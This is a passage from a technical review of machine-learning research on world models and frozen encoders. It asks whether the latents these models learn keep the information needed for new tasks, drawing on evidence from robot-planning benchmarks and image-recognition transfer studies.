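| TD-MPC2 | Images and true velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWorldModel | Images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
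| LeWorldModel | Images and true velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still solve the tasks from images despite such inaccurate rollouts. LeWorldModel had by far the most consistent rollouts from images but earned a total reward of only 151 on CartPole, compared with 757 from the true state. A model's accuracy over short rollouts and the reward an agent earns with it are therefore poor evidence of each other. Swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps of the tested rollouts, so LeWorldModel's errors probably had time to grow.

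DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 can do well with a bad predictor because they also learn a policy or values directly from reward, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest may compensate for the predictor's errors. LeWorldModel lacks this compensation because it learns without rewards and relies on a planner. The compensation is worrying for unanticipated tasks because the old policy and values are no longer useful when the reward changes, and the agent has to rely on the predictor.

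The comparison between models isn't entirely fair, because the LRC test used recordings of random actions. Half of LeWorldModel's training data came from the same kind of random actions, while the other two agents learned from their own behaviour. But this difference can't explain the gap between images and states within each agent. TD-MPC2 was tested on the same random actions in both cases, and its LRC was 97.4% from states and 29.6% from images.

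Velocities explain part of this gap. Across the tasks, the probes' position errors were 0–7% of the control's in most conditions, but their velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% and were consistently larger for models that learned from images. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the model has to estimate its speed from several frames. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cut TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel from three frames to one, the velocity error rose to about 130% of the control's. The velocity information is missing from the input rather than discarded by the encoder, so no change to the training objective could recover it.

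Supplying the true velocities greatly improved TD-MPC2's rollouts, as the table shows, but hardly changed its reward. DreamerV3's rollouts got worse, perhaps because it received the velocities when it encoded a frame but not when it predicted the next latent.

Another experiment used no images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled CartPole's five state variables with up to three layers of a fixed, invertible function, so the input always contained the full state. LeWorldModel solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but failed with two or three. The error in reading positions was about 0.5% of the control's with one layer and over 1.5% with two. An encoder can evidently fail a task without discarding any variable outright, because small errors in the latent are enough to spoil a long plan.

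They also tested their measures by adding noise to a perfect simulator of CartPole. When the transitions were noisy and the encoder was perfect, reward and LRC both fell, but probes still recovered the state perfectly. A team that only probes its encoder will therefore miss every fault in the predictor. LRC fell sharply when only the encoder was noisy, even though reward could stay high, so no single measure is enough.

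Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, not as proof that all latent world models fail this way. They didn't give the agents new rewards, so the link to unanticipated tasks is an inference.

### Tests with changed tasks and environments

*CausalDreamer* covers a wider range of changes. Jha and colleagues start with a 350-million-parameter world model already trained on 200 simulated tasks, whose frozen encoder learned by reconstruction. They add networks that rearrange its latent into four groups, according to whether the agent controls the information and whether that information affects reward. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and a reward predictor reads only the two reward-relevant groups. All four groups together must rebuild the original latent, so the method sorts information without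 having to discard any. They then retrain the predictor on the sorted latents.

In their tests, a score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 1 matches an expert. The average score on ten tasks from the training data rose from 0.175 to 0.199. The next table gives the results for six changed tasks and four new environments, none of which appeared in the training data.

| What changed | Original model | CausalDreamer |
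|---|---|---|
| Background, catching a ball in a cup | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| Background, turning an object with a finger | 0.087 | 0.316 |
| Object, pushing a banana instead of a cube | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| First maze layout | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| Second maze layout | 0.388 | 0.363 |
| Third maze layout | 0.647 | 0.527 |
| Average of the six | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Average of four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

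Sorting the latent helped with new backgrounds and a new object, but scores were lower on all three new mazes, sometimes only slightly. Neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in the new environments. Jha and colleagues ran 20 episodes per task and no significance tests, so the small differences may be due to chance. When they trained the original model for the same number of extra steps without sorting, it scored 0.167 on the familiar tasks, which suggests that extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement there.

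They checked the sorting by changing only the background and measuring how the latent changed. On the cup task, 79% of the change in the sorted latent fell into the groups meant to be reward-irrelevant, compared with 44% in the corresponding part of the original latent. On the finger task, the figures were 74% and 46%. Some of the background therefore still affected the reward-relevant groups.

The failure in new environments is only weak evidence about the encoder. Each model had to predict how an unfamiliar environment would change and to predict its rewards from a short text description. A model could have gotten either prediction wrong even if its encoder had kept every visible detail.

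In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) isolate the change of reward better because they keep the environment the same. They trained agents to reach the centre of the top-right room in two flat mazes and two three-dimensional ones, each with four rooms, then moved the goal to the opposite room. In a fifth environment, the box-pushing game Sokoban, they moved the boxes' target positions.

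Their neurosymbolic models add a step to DreamerV3. A small network reads a few named variables from the latent, such as the agent's coordinates, and a formula computes the reward from those variables alone. When the goal moves, the user replaces the formula. In a maze, for instance, the new formula computes the probability of reaching the goal by multiplying the probability that the agent has the right horizontal coordinate by the probability that it has the right vertical one. The agent can then train a new policy inside its world model without visiting the new task.

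The neurosymbolic models adapted almost immediately in all five environments when they had labels for these variables at every step of training, but they struggled in one of the large mazes when they had labels at only a few places. For comparison, Tamassia and colleagues gave DreamerV3 its old recordings with the new rewards filled in. They trained a new reward predictor and a new policy, once with the rest of the world model frozen and once with all of it trainable. The frozen version failed everywhere, and the fully trainable version succeeded only in the smallest maze.

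DreamerV3's failure to transfer is weaker evidence than it seems that its latents are tied to the old task, because there are other possible explanations. DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in two of the five environments, so its failure to transfer there means little. In the flat mazes, every image shows the whole grid, so training the encoder for reconstruction should have strongly favored keeping the agent's position.

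A neurosymbolic model trained without any labels adapted to the new reward in four of the five environments. It had the same kind of encoder as DreamerV3 and learned the reward from the same relabelled recordings, with its latent dynamics frozen. Missing information is therefore an even less likely explanation for DreamerV3's trouble, which may lie more in learning a rare reward from its latents than in what they contain. Probing the latents for the agent's position could have settled this.

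Tamassia and colleagues also used the models to plan for the new goal without training a new policy. With full labels, planning succeeded in 75.6% of attempts, compared with 79.3% for a planner with a perfect simulator. Most of the failures were therefore due to the planner, and the learned models were almost as useful as the real environment over these distances.

The drawback is that somebody has to name the relevant variables in advance. In the mazes, these are the coordinates, which are enough for a goal anywhere on the map but don't include the direction the agent is facing. The latent probably contains the direction, since the agent has to turn corners. But if a new task rewarded the agent for arriving at the goal facing north, the user would have to train a new predictor to read the direction from the latent before writing the reward.

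## Large pretrained video and image encoders used for robot planning

Most of the agents in these experiments learned their encoders from the same environment they were tested in. Researchers can instead take an encoder that others have trained on millions of images or videos, freeze it, and train only a predictor on recordings of a robot. Nobody chose the encoder's training data for a particular robot task, so nearly every such task is at least partly unanticipated.

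### An early negative result

The early evidence was discouraging, as in Moritz Schneider and colleagues' 2024 paper, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites it in support of one explanation, which is that pretrained latents record textures, lighting and backgrounds that don't affect control, and predicting these details uses up the world model's capacity.

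Much of the later work uses pretrained encoders differently. DINO-WM, for example, keeps the DINOv2 image encoder frozen, trains a predictor on recordings without rewards, and plans towards a goal image. Fu and colleagues compared it with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, trained on the same recordings, on three simulated robot-arm tasks. Neither beat DINO-WM on all three. TD-MPC2 normally relies on rewards to shape its latents, and these recordings had none, so this doesn't contradict the 2024 result. Pretrained encoders may well be most useful when there is no reward to learn from, as when a team doesn't yet know the task.

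### Four video encoders with the same planner

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) compared four frozen video encoders of about 300 million parameters each. V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1 learned by predicting latent representations, and VideoMAEv2 learned by filling in hidden pixels. Google's VideoPrism learned by matching videos with text and by masked prediction.

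They attached a predictor of the same design to each encoder and trained it on two simulated tasks, opening a drawer and closing a door. The planner searches the same way as the one for V-JEPA 2's robot arm, with three rounds of 100 candidate five-action sequences. Its targets are latents of frames from an expert's demonstration, which help it more than a single goal image would.

The next table shows how many attempts succeeded. The three middle columns are for damaged images, and the last is for opening a window, a task no predictor had trained on.

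| Encoder | Clean images | Pixel noise | Snow | Missing patches | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 59 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 35 of 40 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 58 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 16 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 34 of 40 |
| VideoPrism | 19 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 5 of 40 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 21 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 |

With damaged images, V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 attempts, V-JEPA 2 completed 40, VideoPrism 12 and VideoMAEv2 one. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. On the window task, both V-JEPA models succeeded about 90% as often with damaged images as with clean ones.

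The two training tasks were not equally hard, though. In snow, V-JEPA 2.1 closed the door in 28 of 30 attempts. Those were its only successes in snow, so it must have failed to open the drawer every time. Gripping a handle requires more precision than pushing a door shut.

Alrasheed and colleagues also tested whether the predictor was needed by replacing it with an untrained one. In snow, V-JEPA 2.1's score for closing the door fell from 28 to 0. But with clean images, V-JEPA 2 still closed the door in 27 of 30 attempts, because moving towards latents that resemble the demonstration is enough for that task. They report no such test for the window, so the success there may come less from knowledge of how things move than from latents that make a demonstration easy to follow.

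The encoders had trained on real video and never on this simulator, so the window was no newer to them than the drawer. The planning results for all three tasks are therefore evidence about unanticipated tasks, but the tasks are very similar. Each requires the arm to reach a large, visible object and move it along a fixed path. None of them depends on an object's colour, weight or contents.

### What the unsuccessful encoders had kept

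The probes suggest that VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism kept the positions of the arm and the objects. A linear probe on frozen latents located the object with an average error of 9.8 mm for V-JEPA 2, 11.4 mm for V-JEPA 2.1, 18.3 mm for VideoMAEv2 and 20.8 mm for VideoPrism, compared with 84.1 mm for a linear probe on raw pixels. The object's position was therefore easy to read from all four encoders' latents, though V-JEPA's gave it more precisely.

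The predictors' accuracy doesn't explain the failures either. After five predicted steps, the error in the object's position was 19.2 mm with V-JEPA 2.1 and 22.3 mm with VideoMAEv2. After ten steps, it was 29.7 mm and 31.0 mm. These differences are small, yet V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded 59 times and VideoMAEv2 succeeded 21 times.

A more likely explanation is that the planner compares whole latents. If an encoder learned to fill in missing pixels, much of the distance between two of its latents may come from textures and shadows, so a plan that moves the drawer the right way barely improves its score. A probe could then still read the position from the latent, but the position would have little effect on which plan is chosen, as with the variables in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Alrasheed and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by scoring plans with the probe's estimate of the object's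 position instead of the distance between latents. If VideoMAEv2 then did much better, its encoder would not need replacing.

### Pretended actions and reversed videos

Alrasheed and colleagues also tested the encoders without a planner. They mostly used Something-Something v2, which has over 220,000 short videos of people handling objects, sorted into 174 kinds of action. They trained a small network, the same size for every encoder, to classify the action from each encoder's frozen latents.

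In 1,992 of the videos, people only pretend to do something, such as picking up an object or pouring from a cup. The hand moves much as it would in the real action, and often the only visible difference is that nothing happens to the object. The V-JEPA encoders did better than VideoMAEv2 on nearly all of the 22 kinds of pretended action, even though VideoMAEv2 is trained to reconstruct pixels and might be expected to preserve such small details. Their lead was larger on the kinds that depend on fine signs of contact.

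Part of this lead is general, since V-JEPA 2 reached 70.1% over the whole dataset and VideoMAEv2 only 51.8%. We should therefore expect V-JEPA 2 to score higher in most comparisons. The wider gap where contact matters is better evidence, although Alrasheed and colleagues grouped the actions only roughly, by their verbs. Every video in this set shows a pretended action, so a network that also labelled real actions as pretended would not score any lower.

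Playing a video backwards keeps every frame but turns pushing into pulling. Alrasheed and colleagues measured the response to this with

score = r × (1 − cosine similarity),

where r is the share of changed answers that switch to the opposite action, and the cosine similarity compares the latents of the original and reversed videos. It is 1 when two latents point in the same direction. A high score requires the latent to change and the change to make sense. On a second dataset of kitchen videos, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.771 × (1 − 0.366), or 0.49. VideoMAEv2 scored 0.26 and VideoPrism 0.06. On Something-Something v2, the V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism.

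This test ranks the encoders in the same order as the error in the object's position after five predicted steps. Alrasheed and colleagues take this as a sign that encoders that represent the direction of time support better predictions. With only four encoders, two unrelated rankings would match one time in 24, so this is weak evidence. The score also doesn't predict planning success with damaged images, where V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded twice as often as V-JEPA 2 despite scoring lower.

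### Stable latents can be useless

An encoder's latents can change little when its input is damaged and still be a poor basis for recognizing actions. Alrasheed and colleagues blanked out half of the patches in each video and compared the latents before and after. VideoPrism's latents changed the least among the four encoders, with a cosine similarity above 0.98, but the small network that classified actions from those latents was then correct only 2.7% of the time. V-JEPA 2.1's latents changed more, yet accuracy with them was 46.1%. Results on the kitchen videos were similar, with accuracies of 4.2% for VideoPrism and 61.1% for V-JEPA 2.1.

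Two latents can have a high cosine similarity even when the informative part has reversed. Suppose a latent has two numbers, the first always 100 and the second +1 for pushing and −1 for pulling. The cosine similarity between (100, 1) and (100, −1) is 9,999/10,001, or about 0.9998. VideoPrism's latents may contain something like the constant 100. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced whole videos with random noise, the resulting latents still had a similarity above 0.77 to the original ones.

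VideoPrism also had less accuracy to lose, since it reached only about 21% on a similar set of undamaged videos. Even so, a team that chose an encoder for the stability of its latents would have picked the one that was worst at naming actions. Stable latents can still lack useful information, because an encoder that gave every input the same latent would be perfectly stable.

### Six latents in one diffusion model

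Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, asked which latent works best in a diffusion world model. Given the earlier latents and the robot's actions, such a model produces the next latent by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. A decoder then turns the latent into a picture. Nilaksh and colleagues trained these models on Bridge V2, which holds about 60,000 recordings of one type of robot arm, and used the same data, training schedule and main network for every encoder.

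Three of the encoders learned by reconstruction: a standard variational autoencoder (VAE) from an image generator, a variant called VA-VAE, and Cosmos. Nilaksh and colleagues call the other three semantic: V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO (an image encoder related to DINOv2), and SigLIP 2 (which learned from images with text).

To compare the world models, the researchers ran an existing robot policy, OpenVLA, inside each one. OpenVLA chooses actions from a camera frame and an instruction, and here it received generated frames instead of real ones. It attempted each of 20 tasks eight times, and an attempt counted as a success if two vision-language models both classified the generated video as successful.

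In the planning test, the planner receives two real latents and the latent that followed them, and searches for the action that leads to that third latent. Planning error is the distance between the action it finds and the one the robot took. The table gives results for the smallest and largest diffusion models. FID, the picture score, compares the statistics of generated and real frames, and a lower score is better.

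| Encoder | Judged success, small | Judged success, large | Planning error, small | Planning error, large | FID, small | FID, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.169 | 0.350 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 17.4 | 5.4 |
| Cosmos | 0.244 | 0.406 | 0.112 | 0.132 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.084 | 0.093 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Web-DINO | 0.212 | 0.325 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.325 | 0.356 | 0.082 | 0.088 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

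With the small model, V-JEPA 2.1 had twice the judged success of the VAE, and the semantic encoders as a group were ahead by about ten percentage points. This advantage disappeared with the large model, where V-JEPA 2.1 and the VAE were level and Cosmos had the highest success of the five. A large enough diffusion model can apparently learn to use latents that a small one handles badly.

The gap in planning error remained at the larger size, but it reversed when Nilaksh and colleagues trained the small models further on recordings from three cameras instead of one. Planning error fell to 0.047 for the VAE, 0.050 for Cosmos, 0.052 for Web-DINO and 0.056 for V-JEPA 2.1. The reconstruction encoders now had the lowest error, although the quality of their pictures got much worse.

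The reconstruction encoders' advantage in pixel fidelity is clearest when one encodes and decodes a real frame without a world model. The squared pixel error is then roughly three times as large for V-JEPA 2.1 as for the VAE. In generated video, V-JEPA 2.1 had better picture scores with the small model because that model predicted the VAE's latents poorly. The VAE led on FID and a similar score for whole videos only with the large model. The decoders also weren't equally matched, because Nilaksh and colleagues trained the semantic encoders' decoder on the same robot recordings, while the VAE kept its original one.

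### Information that is kept but hard to use

A frame can be rebuilt almost perfectly from the VAE's latents, so they must contain the gripper's position. But when Nilaksh and colleagues trained a network to recover the robot's action from two successive latents, the correlation with the true action was 0.507 for the VAE and 0.829 for V-JEPA 2.1. The network was a transformer, so it could in principle have learned more complicated ways of reading the latents than a linear probe could. This is good evidence that keeping nearly all the information in a frame isn't enough if that information is hard to extract.

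The latents also differ in size, with 16,384 numbers per frame for the VAE and 262,144 for V-JEPA 2.1. To make prediction easier, Nilaksh and colleagues trained adapters that compress the semantic latents from about 1,000 numbers per patch to 96. Comparing the compressed and uncompressed latents is a fairly direct test of discarding, since the encoder, the data and the main network stay the same.

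With V-JEPA 2.1 and the small model, compression left judged success about the same, at 0.362 against 0.344, but the error in planning four steps ahead rose from 0.424 to 0.548, no better than VA-VAE's 0.543. Compression also lowered success on changed instructions, such as opening an oven instead of closing it, from 0.400 to 0.250, though this result is less certain because it rests on 80 attempts in each condition. The adapter was trained to reconstruct V-JEPA 2.1's latents, not to keep what one task needs, yet some precise information about actions still became less usable.

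### Problems with the automated judges

Judged success can mislead because it rises when OpenVLA appears to succeed inside the world model, whether or not it would succeed with a real robot. A world model in which every attempt succeeded would get a perfect score but be useless for evaluating policies. Nilaksh and colleagues don't compare the scores with OpenVLA's success on the real tasks, so a higher score could mean that the model is more accurate or just that it more often shows success where a real robot would fail.

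The judges also disagreed. In videos from the large model with compressed V-JEPA 2.1 latents, one judge counted eight successes in eight attempts at closing the flap of a box, while the other counted two. For pouring almonds into a pot with compressed SigLIP 2 latents, the first judge counted two successes and the second counted eight. Requiring both judges to agree removes some false successes, but it can't correct errors they share. Nilaksh and colleagues had rated the videos with three judges and kept the two that agreed best, but even those agreed only moderately.

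Planning error is more trustworthy here because it doesn't depend on the judges. But the search begins at the true action, so the error only measures how far the model's predictions pull the search away from that action. A planner that had to find the action by itself might do considerably worse.

### Differences between public encoders

Both comparisons use encoders released by other groups, and these encoders differ in much more than their training objectives. V-JEPA 2.1 learned from over a million hours of video with help from a larger teacher network. It also takes larger frames than the others in Alrasheed and colleagues' comparison and gives the planner 576 patches, compared with 256 for V-JEPA 2 and VideoPrism and 196 for VideoMAEv2. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of the objective would require retraining every encoder on the same data, and they say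 only that their results are consistent with such an effect.

They did test one alternative explanation, the amount of data. V-JEPA 1 has the same architecture and objective as V-JEPA 2 but learned from about 2 million clips instead of 22 million. The results differ by test, but the similarity between the latents of the original and reversed kitchen videos was almost the same for V-JEPA 1 (0.367) and V-JEPA 2 (0.366), compared with 0.565 for VideoMAEv2. So more data didn't make the latents more sensitive to the direction of time, which supports the view that the objective did.

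When parts of the kitchen videos were missing, however, V-JEPA 2 kept 84% of its accuracy on average, V-JEPA 1 kept 77% and VideoMAEv2 kept 76%. Latent prediction had almost no advantage over filling in pixels when it was trained on less data and for less time. Alrasheed and colleagues left V-JEPA 1 out of the planning tests, so we don't know how much of V-JEPA 2's success in planning depends on the amount of data.

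VideoPrism's poor results need similar caution, because a mistake in how Alrasheed and colleagues ran it could have gone unnoticed. They could check their set-up against a published score only for V-JEPA 1, where they measured 70.3% and Meta had reported 69.5%. VideoPrism's failure is hard to attribute to learning from text, because SigLIP 2 also learned from text and came close to V-JEPA 2.1 in most of Nilaksh and colleagues' tests.

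Freezing the encoders also matters. An earlier VideoMAE model, smaller than V-JEPA 2, matched frozen V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something v2 with 70.6% after its developers trained the whole network on that dataset's labels. Pixel reconstruction can therefore give a good starting point when labels are available for further training. But it did badly here when the encoder was frozen, which is the condition that matters most for unanticipated tasks.

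### Is broad latent prediction a narrow objective?

V-JEPA 2 discards a good deal of its input, and it did well at tasks its encoder had never trained on. This is evidence that an encoder can omit some pixel detail and still be useful for new tasks. However, V-JEPA 2's training objective wasn't narrow, meaning that it didn't reward keeping only what one task, or a small family of tasks, needs. The encoder learned by predicting the hidden parts of a million hours of video, which contain an enormous range of objects and movements, and no task determined which of them mattered. The results therefore provide very little evidence about how useful an encoder trained to predict one reward would be for new tasks.

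How broad an objective is depends on more than the type of loss. Zhu and colleagues' small model and V-JEPA 2 both learned by latent prediction, but the small model lost the position of the red ball that the agent was meant to move, while V-JEPA 2's latents encoded a simulated object's position to within a centimetre. The variety of the training videos probably accounts for some of this difference. The form of the latent may matter too, since V-JEPA 2 has separate numbers for each patch of the frame, whereas the small model had 128 numbers for the whole scene.

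Breadth also has a limit that neither comparison tests. Latent prediction does little to make an encoder keep an unpredictable variable, like the random bit in Pendharkar's environment. Drawers, doors and windows stay in place between frames, so their positions are easy to predict. A task that required a robot to read a changing number on a screen would test this limit in V-JEPA 2 much better than more tasks with furniture.

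### Signs of lost detail

Nilaksh and colleagues also examined errors in the generated videos. With reconstruction encoders, objects tended to turn into something else. For instance, the VAE's model distorted a white basket and Cosmos's distorted a green towel. With semantic encoders, the task usually remained recognisable but the geometry was off. V-JEPA 2.1's model, for example, didn't open a drawer far enough. These are only a few examples, and the diffusion model or the decoder could have caused the errors. But the examples fit the idea that a semantic latent may record that a drawer is opening without recording exactly how far.

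Meta's *V-JEPA 2.1: Unlocking Dense Features in Video Self-Supervised Learning* adds a training loss for dense features, which are latents that describe what is in each small patch. A latent can be good enough to identify the action in a clip without specifying precisely where a handle ends, which a robot needs to know.

Alrasheed and colleagues found that the new version was far more robust to damaged images than V-JEPA 2 and slightly more accurate at naming actions (71.8% against 70.1%). But linear probes located both the robot's hand and the object slightly less precisely from its latents, and after ten predicted steps the object's position was off by 29.7 mm, compared with 19.7 mm for V-JEPA 2. It was also less sensitive to reversed video. Since the new version also introduced the larger frames and the teacher network, we can't tell whether the new loss caused any of these changes.

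### Compressing a pretrained latent without losing the rest

Fu and colleagues deal with the opposite problem, a pretrained latent that contains too much. Their system, TC-WM, shortens it in a way that is meant to protect both what control needs and some of what it doesn't. It works as follows:

1. Frozen DINOv2 turns the camera frame into a large latent, to which TC-WM adds an encoding of the robot's own readings, such as its joint positions and the state of its gripper.
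2. A linear map compresses these into a short latent.
3. A contrastive loss ties one part of the short latent to the robot's readings at the same moment. A penalty that pushes weights towards zero selects which numbers form this part.
4. A predictor computes the next short latent and the robot's next readings.
5. A linear decoder has to rebuild the original large latent from the whole short one.

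The full loss is the sum of the two prediction errors, a weighted contrastive loss and a weighted reconstruction error. Step 5 makes this encoder different from one trained only for control. Step 3 gives the encoder no reason to keep information about the wallpaper, because the robot's joint readings don't describe it, but step 5 does if the wallpaper changes DINOv2's latent enough.

Planning succeeded more often with TC-WM's latents than with DINO-WM's on all three arm tasks, and about as often as with the best alternative on simpler tasks such as mazes. A random compression of the same DINOv2 latents did badly, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having fewer numbers to predict.

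Fu and colleagues then removed parts of the loss on one of the arm tasks. Without the contrastive loss and the prediction of the robot's readings, the decoded pictures stayed about as good but planning succeeded less often. Removing the reconstruction of DINOv2's latent ruined both the pictures and the planning. Without that term, the short latent collapsed and became trivially easy to predict, which is a simpler explanation for the damage than the loss of broad information. The experiment shows that something has to prevent collapse, but a penalty such as SIGReg might have done so without keeping the extra information. Fu and colleagues would need to test that version to show that the information itself helps.

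The repair is also incomplete because, like linear reconstruction of images, it favours the directions that vary most. A small object that barely changes DINOv2's latent can therefore still be lost. Fu and colleagues report that other methods predicted images better on visually complex tasks, including PushT, and acknowledge that compression can discard fine detail.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, the part of the latent tied to the robot's readings recovers the physical variables up to a linear map and a shift. One condition is that different states lead to different patterns of DINOv2 latents. The theorem therefore applies only if the frozen encoder has not discarded what the task needs.

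TC-WM has a practical advantage over an encoder that was narrow from the start, because DINOv2 stays unchanged and still computes its full latent for every frame. If a new task needs information that DINOv2 kept but the short latent lacks, a team can train another linear map and a new predictor on the same recordings. This takes much less compute than training a new encoder.

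## Evidence from image recognition on narrow training and transfer

Image recognition offers many more transfer tests than robotics does. Researchers train an encoder on one collection of labelled photographs, freeze it, and train a linear classifier on its latents to tell apart things the original labels did not distinguish, such as different models of car. These tests need little computation, so an experiment can cover many tasks and repeated training runs.

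The results matter for world models because a planner, like a classifier, can't use information that a frozen encoder has discarded. But a photograph doesn't show velocities or the effects of actions, so image tests can't show whether an encoder keeps them. These tests also leave out the predictor and the planner, so an encoder may pass every image test and still be bad for planning. For example, the planner's fixed distance between latents may give too little weight to a feature that a classifier can read from them.

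### Higher ImageNet accuracy and worse transfer

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine losses for training on ImageNet, whose labels sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained eight copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, with each loss. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the final latents to classify images from eight other datasets. The table gives the accuracy for four of the losses.

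| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Softmax cross-entropy is the usual loss. Replacing it with cosine softmax, which looks only at the direction of the latent, gained 0.9 points on ImageNet and cost 23.6 points on car models. Class separation helps to explain why. It is

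1 − (average distance between images of the same class) / (average distance between any two images).

If every convertible had the same latent, and likewise for every other class, the separation would be 1. A classifier could then recognise convertibles perfectly but never tell one model of convertible from another. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and transfer accuracy was −0.93. Accuracy on pet breeds fell least, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes.

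The losses differ in several ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting of cosine softmax, its temperature. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% but lowered accuracy on car models from 62.9% to 45.1%. Raising it again to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% and lowered accuracy on car models to 25.7%. Training can therefore make an encoder narrower without improving its performance on the original task.

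Encoders with high class separation did have one advantage. When the researchers discarded the ImageNet classifier and trained a new one from only 40,000 images, these encoders did much better than those trained with the usual loss. The narrow encoder in the earlier ten-feature example likewise needed fewer labels to relearn the old task.

### Features that training finds and then loses

A network can also drop a feature because another feature already provides the information it needs for the training task. Suppose the shape of an animal's ears and the shape of its tail each identify its species perfectly. Once the encoder records the ears, recording the tail doesn't improve its accuracy at identifying species, but a later task may be to sort the animals by their tails.

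Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, state this more exactly. Let C(Φ) be the lowest expected loss of any linear classifier that uses the set of features Φ. Then Φ₁ contains something that Φ₂ lacks if

C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C(Φ₂).

If both sets are the best possible for the training task, combining them can't lower the loss on that task. But C depends on the labels and the data, so the combination may still be much better for a new task.

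To test this, they trained several copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in random details such as their starting values, then joined the copies' latents end to end. The new task was to identify species in iNaturalist photographs.

| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% |
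| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% |

Using ten separately trained networks raised accuracy by less than three points on ImageNet but by almost twelve on species recognition. Size can't explain the species gain, since a wide network with more parameters gained less than one point on that task. When the researchers trained several networks as one, a single component contributed nearly all the accuracy, and the components' individual accuracies differed by as much as 73 points.

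In another experiment, they joined five snapshots from a single training run. On tasks with one or five labelled examples per class, this worked about as well as joining five separate networks, and much better than the best single snapshot. The network had evidently learned useful features during training and then lost them. The result is also some evidence that a longer latent need not cause overfitting when labels are scarce.

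Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, makes the loss of features worse. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it raised accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when Zhang and Bottou reused the encoder for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, weight decay lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and reused the encoder for CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy only from 78.9% to 75.9%. The two target tasks aren't equally hard, but the smaller drop is what one would expect if training on more classes helps an encoder keep features.

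Joining ten encoders would greatly increase the computation a robot needs, because its predictor would have to predict ten times as many numbers. Zhang and Bottou also trained one network to reproduce the outputs of several, which kept part of the benefit. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy was about 67% with ordinary training, 73% with one network that imitated 20, and 76% with all 20 joined. This test changes the input rather than the task, but it suggests that a single encoder can hold more information than it learns through ordinary training.

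### Training for invariance to colour and rotation

Contrastive encoders often learn by matching altered copies of the same photograph, so the designer's choice of alterations partly determines what the encoder discards. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured this effect with MoCo, a contrastive method, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They used a linear classifier to predict which of four orientations a picture had (guessing would score 25%). Its accuracy was 61.1% with the usual alterations. When the training also rotated the copies, that accuracy fell to 43.3%, and accuracy at naming objects fell from 81.0% to 79.4%.

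Their alternative, LooC, makes several copies of each photograph, including one with the same rotation as the original view but different colours, and one with the same colours but a different rotation. One small network attached to the encoder has to match only the copies that share a rotation, and another only those that share colours. Both networks read the same latent, so it has to retain the angle and the colours. Accuracy rose to 65.2% on the rotation task and was 80.2% on objects.

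The evidence on other tasks is more mixed. On a set of about a thousand species, the best version of LooC reached 46.1%, compared with 36.2% for plain MoCo. But training plain MoCo to ignore rotation and texture as well as colour raised its score to 39.5%, and giving it extra layers like LooC's raised it to 43.4%. The LooC version in that comparison reached 45.9%, so keeping the alterations separate added only 2.5 points. Training an encoder to ignore rotation can evidently improve its other features enough to help on some new tasks, even though it badly hurts performance on a task about rotation.

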